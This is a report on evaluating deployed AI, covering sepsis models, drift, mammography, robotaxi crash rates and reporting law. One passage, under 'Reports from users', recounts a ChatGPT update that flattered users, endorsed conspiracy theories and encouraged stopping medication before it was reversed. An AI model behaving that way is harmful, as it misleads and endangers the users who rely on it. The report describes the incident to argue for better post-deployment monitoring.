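No single test can show whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers use hospital records to infer who had it and when it began. The Mass General Brigham researchers scored the same predictions for the same patients against three common definitions of sepsis. The PPVs in the table are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

| Definition | Main purpose | Cases | AUROC | PPV |
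|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Judging the quality of hospitals' care | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Changing only the definition of sepsis moved the AUROC by nine points. Which definition makes the model look best depends on the metric. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gives the highest PPV, partly because more than twice as many patients meet its criteria.

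The dispute over the first version was largely about definitions. Researchers at the University of Michigan measured an AUROC of 0.63, where Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, by Malcom, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from hospital billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered its definition imprecise and of little clinical use. Both figures can therefore be right, but a hospital that saw only Epic's could not have known that it was based on cases doctors had already recognised and billed as sepsis.

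Even a single definition can be interpreted in different ways. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and organ failure, but doesn't specify which of the two marks the onset. In *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of model on intensive care records from a Boston hospital, with onset defined as the organ failure, the suspicion of infection, or whichever came first. The weakest model scored 0.844 on the onset that was easiest to predict, while the strongest scored 0.829 on the hardest. Someone comparing those two scores from separate papers would have picked the weaker model.

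Much of this effect came from differences in which patients were excluded. The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care, so changing the definition of onset also changed who was left out. When they excluded the same patients under every definition, the weakest model's AUROC varied by 1.5 points instead of more than six. A provider that states its definition but not its exclusions therefore omits information that can matter just as much.

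### Inputs that exist because staff already suspect the problem

A model can perform well in testing by detecting what staff have already noticed. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics and blood tests, and these orders go into the electronic record. The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's risk score could rise because the doctor had already acted. An alert at that point is correct but gives the doctor no new information.

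Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's performance came from such late scores. They used data from 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and recomputed the results without the scores that came too late to help. They counted orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as signs of treatment. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood of patients with sepsis.

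| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, treatment or testing had begun before the patient met the formal definition, so the usual precaution of ignoring scores after the onset of sepsis was not enough. Once the researchers also removed the scores that followed a doctor's first response, the model did no better than guessing.

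Early scores rest on fewer measurements, so any model would probably do worse on them, which explains part of this fall. But the order in which the signs appeared also fits the suspicion that the model's scores were following the doctors' actions. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when only scores from before the first blood culture were counted, but it hardly changed when the cutoff was the first order for fluids, a much less common sign.

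Epic revised the model in 2022, and the second version seems to depend far less on what doctors have already done. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems and found that the AUROC fell by no more than three points when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Mass General Brigham, under the Sepsis-3 definition, removing scores after antibiotics or cultures did not change the AUROC, but removing those after the first lactate test lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75. The researchers nevertheless conclude that performance did not drop significantly before doctors recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

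Removing every late score still leaves one form of circularity. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a doctor took a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, it can help create the case it is then credited with predicting. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but note that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched to the new version. The definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, who are the patients a warning could help most.

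### A similar AUROC with a different alert burden

The study by Wong and colleagues covers 227,091 hospital encounters and reports AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, which are in line with Epic's own figures or better. Epic's staff had told the researchers in a video meeting that the model scored 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The Mass General Brigham researchers quote a different range, 0.84 to 0.88, from what appears to be the same validation. Whichever range is correct, Epic did not overstate the AUROC of its second model, though it seems to have overstated that of its first.

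Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases. The two rows marked with an asterisk are calculated from their results.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Prevalence of sepsis after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
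| Score needed for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per 1,000* | about 190 | about 150 | about 80 | about 50 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if excluded cases count as missed* | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

Michigan and Oregon have similar AUROCs, but an alert in Oregon is twice as likely to be right. MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland, has the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis is much rarer among its patients. For every 1,000 patients, staff in Michigan would need to respond to nearly four times as many flagged patients as staff in Cleveland. The AUROC doesn't measure any of these differences, so a hospital that uses it to plan staffing could badly misjudge how many staff it needs.

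Several differences between the hospitals probably contribute. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department, where it is usually easier to recognise than in patients who develop it after days in hospital. Michigan and Oregon are large referral centres whose patients have more complicated illnesses and stay longer. Longer stays mean more scores, and each score is another chance of a false alarm. The typical patient received 93 scores in Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth.

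The threshold needed for the same sensitivity ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory. Each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients before using it, so a score of 30 doesn't mean the same thing everywhere, and it doesn't mean a 30% risk of sepsis. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. Mass General Brigham found that the best-balanced threshold was 9 for all its patients but 18 for those admitted from the emergency department, so one threshold may not suit a whole hospital.

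Epic's end-of-life index performed differently in two places even at the same threshold. At a score of 45, it had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% among patients with metastatic cancer, but 23% and 98% among older adults in general. Patel and colleagues recommend that each hospital choose its threshold by weighing the benefits and harms for its own patients. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so differing thresholds can't explain why outside studies found lower AUROCs than Epic had, although Patel and colleagues list them as a possible reason.

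The 60% sensitivity figure excludes some of the most urgent cases. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, because these early scores are too erratic. The researchers therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity in Michigan to 42%. Some of these patients will have been so obviously ill that nobody needed an alert, but a hospital that buys the model to catch sepsis early should know that it may have no usable score for up to three in ten cases.

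All four health systems in the study had adjusted the model, so the results may not apply to a hospital that uses it as delivered. The test also seems to have been easier than earlier ones. The first version of the model, which ran in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84, well above its results in most earlier studies. Including people who came to the emergency department and went home probably raised both versions' scores. The second version still beat the first at every site, so the improvement is real, but comparing its 0.92 with the old 0.65 would exaggerate it.

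### Drift

Hospitals change after they install an AI system. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, studied how such changes affect a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. They trained it on 133,814 visits to a hospital in Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017, then ran it unchanged on the 455,496 visits of the next six years.

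The model's AUROC was 0.860 for the first two years and averaged 0.875 afterwards, but the average error in its forecast of the number of beds needed each day rose from 0.04 to 7.4. The hospital admitted roughly 60 emergency patients a day, so the forecast was off by about 12%. The model still ranked patients well, but its probabilities no longer added up to the right number of admissions, which managers need to know to provide enough beds.

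The initial error of 0.04 is misleadingly low because it comes from the same years of data the researchers used to build the model. Some increase would be expected in any new year. But retraining the model every three or six months on all the data so far reduced the average error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds, so much of the increase came from drift. The mix of complaints that brought patients in had changed most, and the worst quarter coincided with the region's first large wave of COVID-19. Even the retrained models became less accurate over time, perhaps because their training data contained more old visits than recent ones. The study covers one hospital, and nobody there acted on the forecasts.

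Changes in how a hospital works can affect an AI system's performance more than changes in its patients do. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Calibration worsened in all four, often before any change in how well they ranked patients. The decline was more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patient population. For example, a model's performance can decline when a laboratory starts delivering results an hour later, even if the model and the patients stay the same. Kopanitsa does not name the systems, and associations in four systems can't establish the cause, but the order of events is consistent with what happened in Perth.

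Drift may not appear over short periods. The Mass General Brigham researchers found no drift in the sepsis model over six months, but the differences in Perth took years to become large.

### How people use the output

Most published figures describe a system working alone, while in practice a person decides what to tell it and whether to follow its advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much this changes the results. In late 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

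The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the health service's website. Each group supplied 600 answers.

Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without a language model chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

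The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, far less often than when they had the full scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary details. Sometimes the model was at fault. For example, when two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, it told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The larger loss came afterwards, when participants failed to pick out the right suggestion. About 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of those in the participants' final answers, so people chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

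The gap in naming conditions may be somewhat exaggerated. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap in choosing the right care, which doesn't have this problem, is much smaller. The participants were also healthy people reading about symptoms, without the fear or first-hand knowledge of someone who has them. All three models date from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, though Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher test scores will lead to better results with real users.

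Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with people, would not have revealed the problem. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which participants using the models scored below 20%. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

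People can also do better with a system than without it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women either to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, as usual, or to a procedure that included AI. The software assigned each examination to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

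The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to consider AI acceptable if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit. The trial therefore shows that AI did not make screening much worse on this measure, but it does not show whether AI prevented any interval cancers. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the radiologists found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to be noticed within two years without screening, and finding those would raise sensitivity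 without reducing interval cancers.

The radiologists did this with less reading than usual. The trial measured the whole procedure on women who had come for ordinary screening, and included follow-up to find the cancers that the procedure had missed. A Swedish clinic that uses the software in the same way has good reason to expect similar results. A clinic that lets the software clear women without any radiologist looking would be relying on a trial of a different procedure.

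## Measuring performance after deployment

A trial like the Swedish one follows its patients for a set time, but clinics go on using the software afterward. To measure its performance then, evaluators have to compute a rate from ordinary use, such as missed cancers per 1,000 women or crashes per million miles. They need a definition of the event, a way to find every event that fits it, and a figure for exposure, which is the amount of use in which an event could have occurred. To judge whether the rate is good, they also need a comparator, which is a person or system with a rate measured in the same way under similar conditions.

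Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people often compare deployed systems using data that someone collected for another purpose, such as finding defects. They describe four mismatches that can spoil the comparison:

- Construct: the event that people count does not represent the ability they want to judge.
- Exposure: the systems had different amounts of use, or nobody knows how much.
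- Domain: the systems worked in different conditions, or the claim covers conditions in which the system has never worked.
- Capture: one organisation detects or reports more of its events than another.

Their paper contains no crash rates of its own, but its main example is automated driving, where all four mismatches have caused trouble.

### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies that tested automated cars on its roads to report every "disengagement", in which the safety driver took over because of a technical failure or some other concern. The last annual figures cover more than 9 million test miles, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies", although anyone could divide a company's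 miles by its disengagements and rank the results.

Suppose two companies each test identical software for 100,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they take over 50 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until the car is about to make a mistake, and they take over five times. The second company looks ten times as good, although the first is testing more carefully. In practice, companies also chose their own routes and did not have to report disengagements in commercial services running under a deployment permit.

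In April 2026 the California DMV dropped the reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they gave no "meaningful safety insights", because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. Commenters had asked for the change, partly to spare companies the work of reporting such takeovers.

California's new rules for autonomous vehicles, which are taking effect in stages, require data on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles driven, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A takeover by a test driver now counts only if a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. The February proposal defined hard braking as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on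 roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

The mileage is probably the most useful addition, because it covers commercial services as well as tests. A company can't change the count of hard-braking events by redefining them, but the count still may not reflect how well the car drives. A car may brake hard because it mistook a shadow for a wall or because a child ran into the road, and cars in dense traffic will brake hard more often. Companies also still have to judge what counts as a system failure. If a car misjudges a gap while all its components are working, the company might decide that nothing malfunctioned.

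### What federal crash reports can show

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has collected crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current duties. The order names 106 companies, which must report certain crashes if automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It covers self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a person watches the road. Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or inflate an airbag. For self-driving cars, they must also report less serious crashes every month, including those with more than $1,000 of expected damage.

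NHTSA uses the reports to look for defects, and they suit that purpose well because one strange crash can justify an investigation even if nobody knows how many miles the fleet has driven. But the reports can't show which company's cars are safer. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 89 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have told the police, Cruise had 50 and Zoox had 10, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of its research. Waymo had the most crashes, but it also runs a large taxi service, and the other two did not publish the mileage needed to compute their crash rates.

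Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they learn about. Driverless taxis carry sensors that record even slight contact, but the maker of a privately owned car may hear of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post after two weeks and of another from federal investigators after a month. Consumer Reports wants any manufacturer that can receive crash data from its cars to be required to look for crashes.

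Comparing crash counts over time can also mislead. NHTSA introduced the $1,000 reporting threshold in June 2025, so a company could report fewer crashes after that date without its vehicles driving any better.

Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage and to verify the reports independently. The agency declined both requests in May 2026, saying that the programme is not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, that collecting mileage would add to companies' work, and that verification would delay urgent reports. The concern about delay is reasonable, though an agency could verify a report after receiving it. The objection about added work is weaker now that California requires companies operating there to report mileage. MITRE (2025) also pooled mileage from several carmakers for a study of driver assistance. The carmakers recorded mileage in different ways, but the results were consistent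 with earlier research.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, a list of its crashes and a comparison with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers on the same kinds of streets.

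Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, while human drivers would have been in about 1,023, a reduction of about 82%. With that many crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone is only about 79% to 85%. The estimate of human drivers' crashes is a larger source of uncertainty.

Using different units can distort a comparison of crash rates. Waymo counts how many of its vehicles crash, so it has to count crashed human-driven vehicles too. Nationally, there are 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would make its crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.8 times as high as it is.

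People also don't report every crash. NHTSA estimates that the police don't hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raised the human rate to include them. Without this correction, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and the reduction would be 1 − 0.67/2.56, or about 74%. This test is harsh on Waymo because it assumes that human drivers report every injury crash. Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, without correcting for unreported ones, so the overall conclusion does not depend on the 32% estimate.

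*Rise of the machines*, by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the IIHS, removed the Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, instead of adjusting the human figures. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, or 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%.

This is valuable support from outside the company, but it covers less than a fifth of the miles in Waymo's current figures. The researchers had to judge each crash from a written description, which was sometimes partly or completely blacked out. They also relied on Waymo for the mileage, and two of them had previously co-written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

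The two studies can also be used to check the human rates. The table shows injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, and its middle column is calculated by removing Waymo's 32% correction.

| Area | Waymo's human rate | Without the correction | IIHS's human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

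The rates for Phoenix and Los Angeles agree closely, but Waymo's rate for San Francisco is more than three times the IIHS's rate. The IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the places where its cars drive most, and crashes are more common in dense districts. The IIHS researchers also noticed a sudden change in the official mileage for San Francisco in 2024, which may be an error.

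San Francisco accounts for about 553 of the 1,023 crashes expected of human drivers. If we use the IIHS rate there and drop the correction everywhere, the expected total falls to about 426 and Waymo's reduction to 57%. Waymo's approach is probably fairer, since a taxi in central San Francisco faces more danger than a car in a suburb, but the size of the reduction then depends on how well Waymo has modelled that danger. Waymo publishes mileage and human crash counts for small areas of each city, so other researchers can test the model.

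Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than driving skill. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes the IIHS studied had no one inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as crashes that caused an injury. This suggests that empty cars explain only a small part of the reduction.

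Some critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" better than nothing but still an unlivable standard. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car safe. The average is still the right comparison for estimating how many injuries Waymo's cars prevent if they replace ordinary driving, but not for deciding whether Waymo could reasonably have avoided a particular crash. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compute a rate for sober, attentive drivers, but it cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent car models with human drivers.

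Lin and colleagues point out that in all such studies, the company with the best data also has an interest in the result. Excluding the company would make a good study impossible, so they propose an "evaluation contract". Before using the data, evaluators would write down what they want to claim, which event and exposure they will use, which conditions the claim covers, how the events get recorded, and who controls the data and the comparator. For Waymo, such a contract would support a claim about injury crashes per mile on ordinary streets in five urban areas up to June 2026, but not about snow, motorways, another company's cars or Waymo's next software version.

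### How many miles it takes

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference in the death rate. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the standard calculation. At the time, the United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the national rate.

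Waymo's mileage is now close to that distance, but the distance required depends on what its cars are compared with. Human drivers in the IIHS study were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counted by vehicle. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. If Waymo's cars had been in two, the difference could still be due to chance.

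Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. If a fleet's true death rate were 20% below the national average, the difference would typically become statistically significant only after about 7 billion miles, and the company would have changed its software many times by then.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or about 3 instead of 58. But it counts such a crash only once a police report confirms the severity, and marks the case as unknown until then. Each unknown case that turned out to be serious would lower the reduction by 1.7 percentage points.

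### Errors that nobody notices at first

People usually notice a car crash at once, but a melanoma that DERM wrongly clears may go unnoticed until the patient returns. Regulators are still working out how to measure the performance of such systems in use. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, has asked for public comment on the question.

The simplest method is to wait for the outcome, but early results look too good. Suppose a hospital's screening software catches 160 cancers in its first year and misses 40, a sensitivity of 80%. If the missed cancers are found evenly over the two years after each test, only about 10 will be known at the end of the first year, and the hospital would calculate a sensitivity of 160/170, or 94%. It can avoid this by including only patients tested at least two years ago, but the result may then describe software it no longer uses. For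 an earlier warning, it can compare the number of missed cancers found within six months of the test in successive groups of patients. This shows whether the software is getting worse, but not how many cancers it misses in total. Neither approach works well if many patients move away and the hospital never learns their outcomes.

Hospitals can get an answer sooner by having experts review a random sample of the cases the software cleared. But errors may be rare. If 1 in 500 cleared patients has a melanoma, a review of 500 patients has a 37% chance of finding none. Reviewers can find more errors by sampling more heavily from cases just below the decision threshold. Suppose 20 of 10,000 cleared patients have a melanoma, and 16 of these are among the 2,000 with the highest scores. A random sample of 1,000 patients would contain two melanomas on average, while a sample of 800 of those high-scoring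 patients and 200 of the others would contain six or seven.

The hospital must weight the results, because each of the 200 represents 40 patients. One melanoma among the 200 would add 40 to the estimated total, so the estimate can be very unstable. Experts also make mistakes, especially if they work from the same blurred photograph as the software or know the software's result.

### Alarms for drift

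An average over a long period can hide a recent decline in performance. If Waymo's rate of injury crashes had doubled over its latest 10 million miles, its overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to about 0.70 per million. Detecting such a change requires examining recent results separately, but chance affects smaller samples more. At the usual rate, 10 million miles would bring about 7 injury crashes, with a 2% chance of 13 or more. Across 27 such stretches, there would be a 42% chance of at least one with 13 or more crashes, even if the underlying rate had not changed.

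Statisticians have methods that allow for repeated checking. One of the oldest, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, adds up small excesses until they are too large to ignore:

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + errors this week − k), with an alarm when S exceeds h

For a program that normally makes 10 errors a week, the hospital might set k to 12 and h to 15. In a normal week the sum tends to fall back towards zero, so false alarms are rare. If the program starts making 15 errors a week, the sum grows by about 3 a week and the alarm goes off after five or six weeks on average. If it makes only 11, the alarm may take years to go off. A lower h would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, which is the same kind of trade-off as in setting the program's own threshold.

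This alarm relies on data about errors, which may take two years to appear. Hospitals can immediately monitor the inputs instead, such as patients' ages or the share of missing blood tests, or the outputs, such as the number of alerts per day. But a change in the patients doesn't always harm performance, and performance can decline while the inputs look normal. Whether an alarm goes off also depends on the metric it uses. In the Perth study of hospital admissions, an alarm based on the AUROC would not have gone off while the forecasts of beds became much less accurate.

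An alarm also doesn't show why a number has changed. The new federal damage threshold for crash reports, for example, could reduce the number of reported crashes, which could look like a sudden improvement in driving. Somebody with the authority to switch the system off has to investigate each alarm.

### Alerts that prevent the outcome

When doctors act on a model's warning and prevent the harm it predicted, the warning can look like a false alarm in the records. Suppose a model flags 100 hospital patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses another 10 who would also deteriorate. Its positive predictive value (PPV) is 40% and its sensitivity is 80%. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half of the 40 cases, the records show only 20 flagged patients who deteriorated, so the PPV appears to be 20%. Sensitivity appears to be 67%, because the model flagged 20 of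 the 30 patients who deteriorated. The more cases doctors prevent, the less accurate the model appears. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it may learn to classify patients like those the doctors saved as not at risk.

Hospitals can avoid this by running the model silently, without showing its alerts to staff, as in the Tufts study of the sepsis model. A silent test measures the model's predictions properly but not its effect on patients, and its results go out of date. Hospitals could solve both problems by continuing to hide a random share of alerts, but this is hard to justify once they believe that the alerts save lives. A fairer approach is to introduce the system on different wards at different times, in random order, and compare how many patients deteriorate with and without it. This measures the effect on patients, which is what the hospital cares about, but it doesn't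 show whether a poor result came from the model or from staff who ignored it. The comparison is also no longer possible once every ward has the system.

### Reports from users

All these methods test for problems that someone has thought of in advance, but users can find others. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and people soon complained online that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged them to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that the complaints worked partly by luck, because the flattery affected many users and made for funny posts. A fault that harmed only a few people, or made for dull posts, might have gone unnoticed.

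Dai and colleagues propose a permanent system in which anyone affected by a particular AI product can report a bad experience. An administrator, which could be the developer, an organisation that uses the product or an outside body, would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern emerged. Existing AI incident databases differ because they mostly collect separate news stories about many systems. The researchers know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that meets their definition.

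Dai and colleagues' main model is the American system for reporting side effects of vaccines. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccinations, and later analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk was mainly among younger men, which no single report could have shown. By contrast, the American consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Customers get answers, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from analysing the complaints together.

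Deciding when reports amount to a pattern takes the same kind of statistics as detecting drift. Dai and colleagues designed a test that repeatedly checks incoming reports for groups suffering unusual harm while limiting false alarms. The test depends on groups not differing too much in how readily they report harm. Suppose 1 in 10 harmed people send a report in one group and 1 in 50 in another. If the first group sends 100 reports and the second sends 40, then 1,000 people were harmed in the first group and 2,000 in the second. Because reporting rates differ, the number of reports can't be converted into an error rate without other data.

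Dai and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. Reports are one-sided and may be too noisy or biased to use, and people may submit false ones to damage a product. Others may not report because it takes too much effort or they don't know they can. Even when reports are good, a developer doesn't have to fix the problems they reveal, and if it runs the reporting system, it can keep the findings to itself. An outside body is more independent but often depends on temporary funding. UberCheats, a browser extension they mention as an earlier outside audit, no longer exists.

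Another limit, which better funding would not remove, is that people can report only what they notice. Users may report a chatbot's flattery within days, but a patient whose melanoma the software has just wrongly judged harmless may not know there is an error to report.

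## What current law requires to be reported

A patient who can't notice an error depends on someone else being required to look for errors and report them. Several laws now impose such duties for AI systems, in addition to the crash reporting required for automated cars. They differ a lot in what a company has to report, and only some require a figure for how well the system works.

### High-risk systems under the European AI Act

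The AI Act's most detailed reporting rules apply to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it belongs to a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under one of the European laws listed in Annex I. Software like DERM would come under Annex I.

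| Provision | Who reports | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 15 | Provider | Accuracy levels and metrics, in the instructions for use | Deployers | With the product |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Metrics and the reasons for choosing them, test reports, expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups | Authorities and outside assessors | Ready before sale, then kept up to date |
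| Article 26 | Deployer | Risks and serious incidents noticed while monitoring the system | Provider and authorities | Immediately for a serious incident |
| Article 72 | Provider | Data on performance in use | No regular recipient | Throughout the system's life |
| Article 73 | Provider | Serious incidents | National authority | Within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and some other cases |

In these provisions, "accuracy" means a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. The definition comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asked Europe's standards bodies to work out the technical details. The Commission warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", the share of right answers, which it treats as one possible metric among several. A provider can therefore declare sensitivity,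 NPV or another metric if it can justify the choice. This is sensible, since a rule based on the share of right answers would favour the program that always answers "no melanoma" over DERM.

The Act doesn't set a minimum for any metric either. *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the system must maintain throughout its life. The appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, defines that purpose by the provider's promotional materials and sales statements as well as its instructions for use. A company that advertised its software for "ruling out cancer" would therefore have trouble arguing later that the software was intended only for melanoma.

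Deployers will get an accuracy figure but not necessarily the evidence behind it. The instructions must mention known circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. But neither Article 13 nor Article 15 requires a confidence interval, the number of test cases or the unit of analysis. The provider of a sepsis model could declare a patient-level AUROC of 0.86 without mentioning that the AUROC was 0.62 when computed per prediction. Annex IV requires a description of the test data and signed test reports, but hospitals have no general right to see that documentation, and smaller companies may supply it in a simplified form.

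The public will see even less. An EU register will include the instructions for most Annex III systems, though not for those used in policing or migration. The Act doesn't require providers of medical devices to put their instructions in this register.

Article 72 comes closest to requiring measurement of how a system performs in use. Providers must collect and analyse performance data, including data from deployers, for as long as the system is in service. However, they don't have to publish the results or regularly send them to an authority, so an authority that wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen since launch has to request them.

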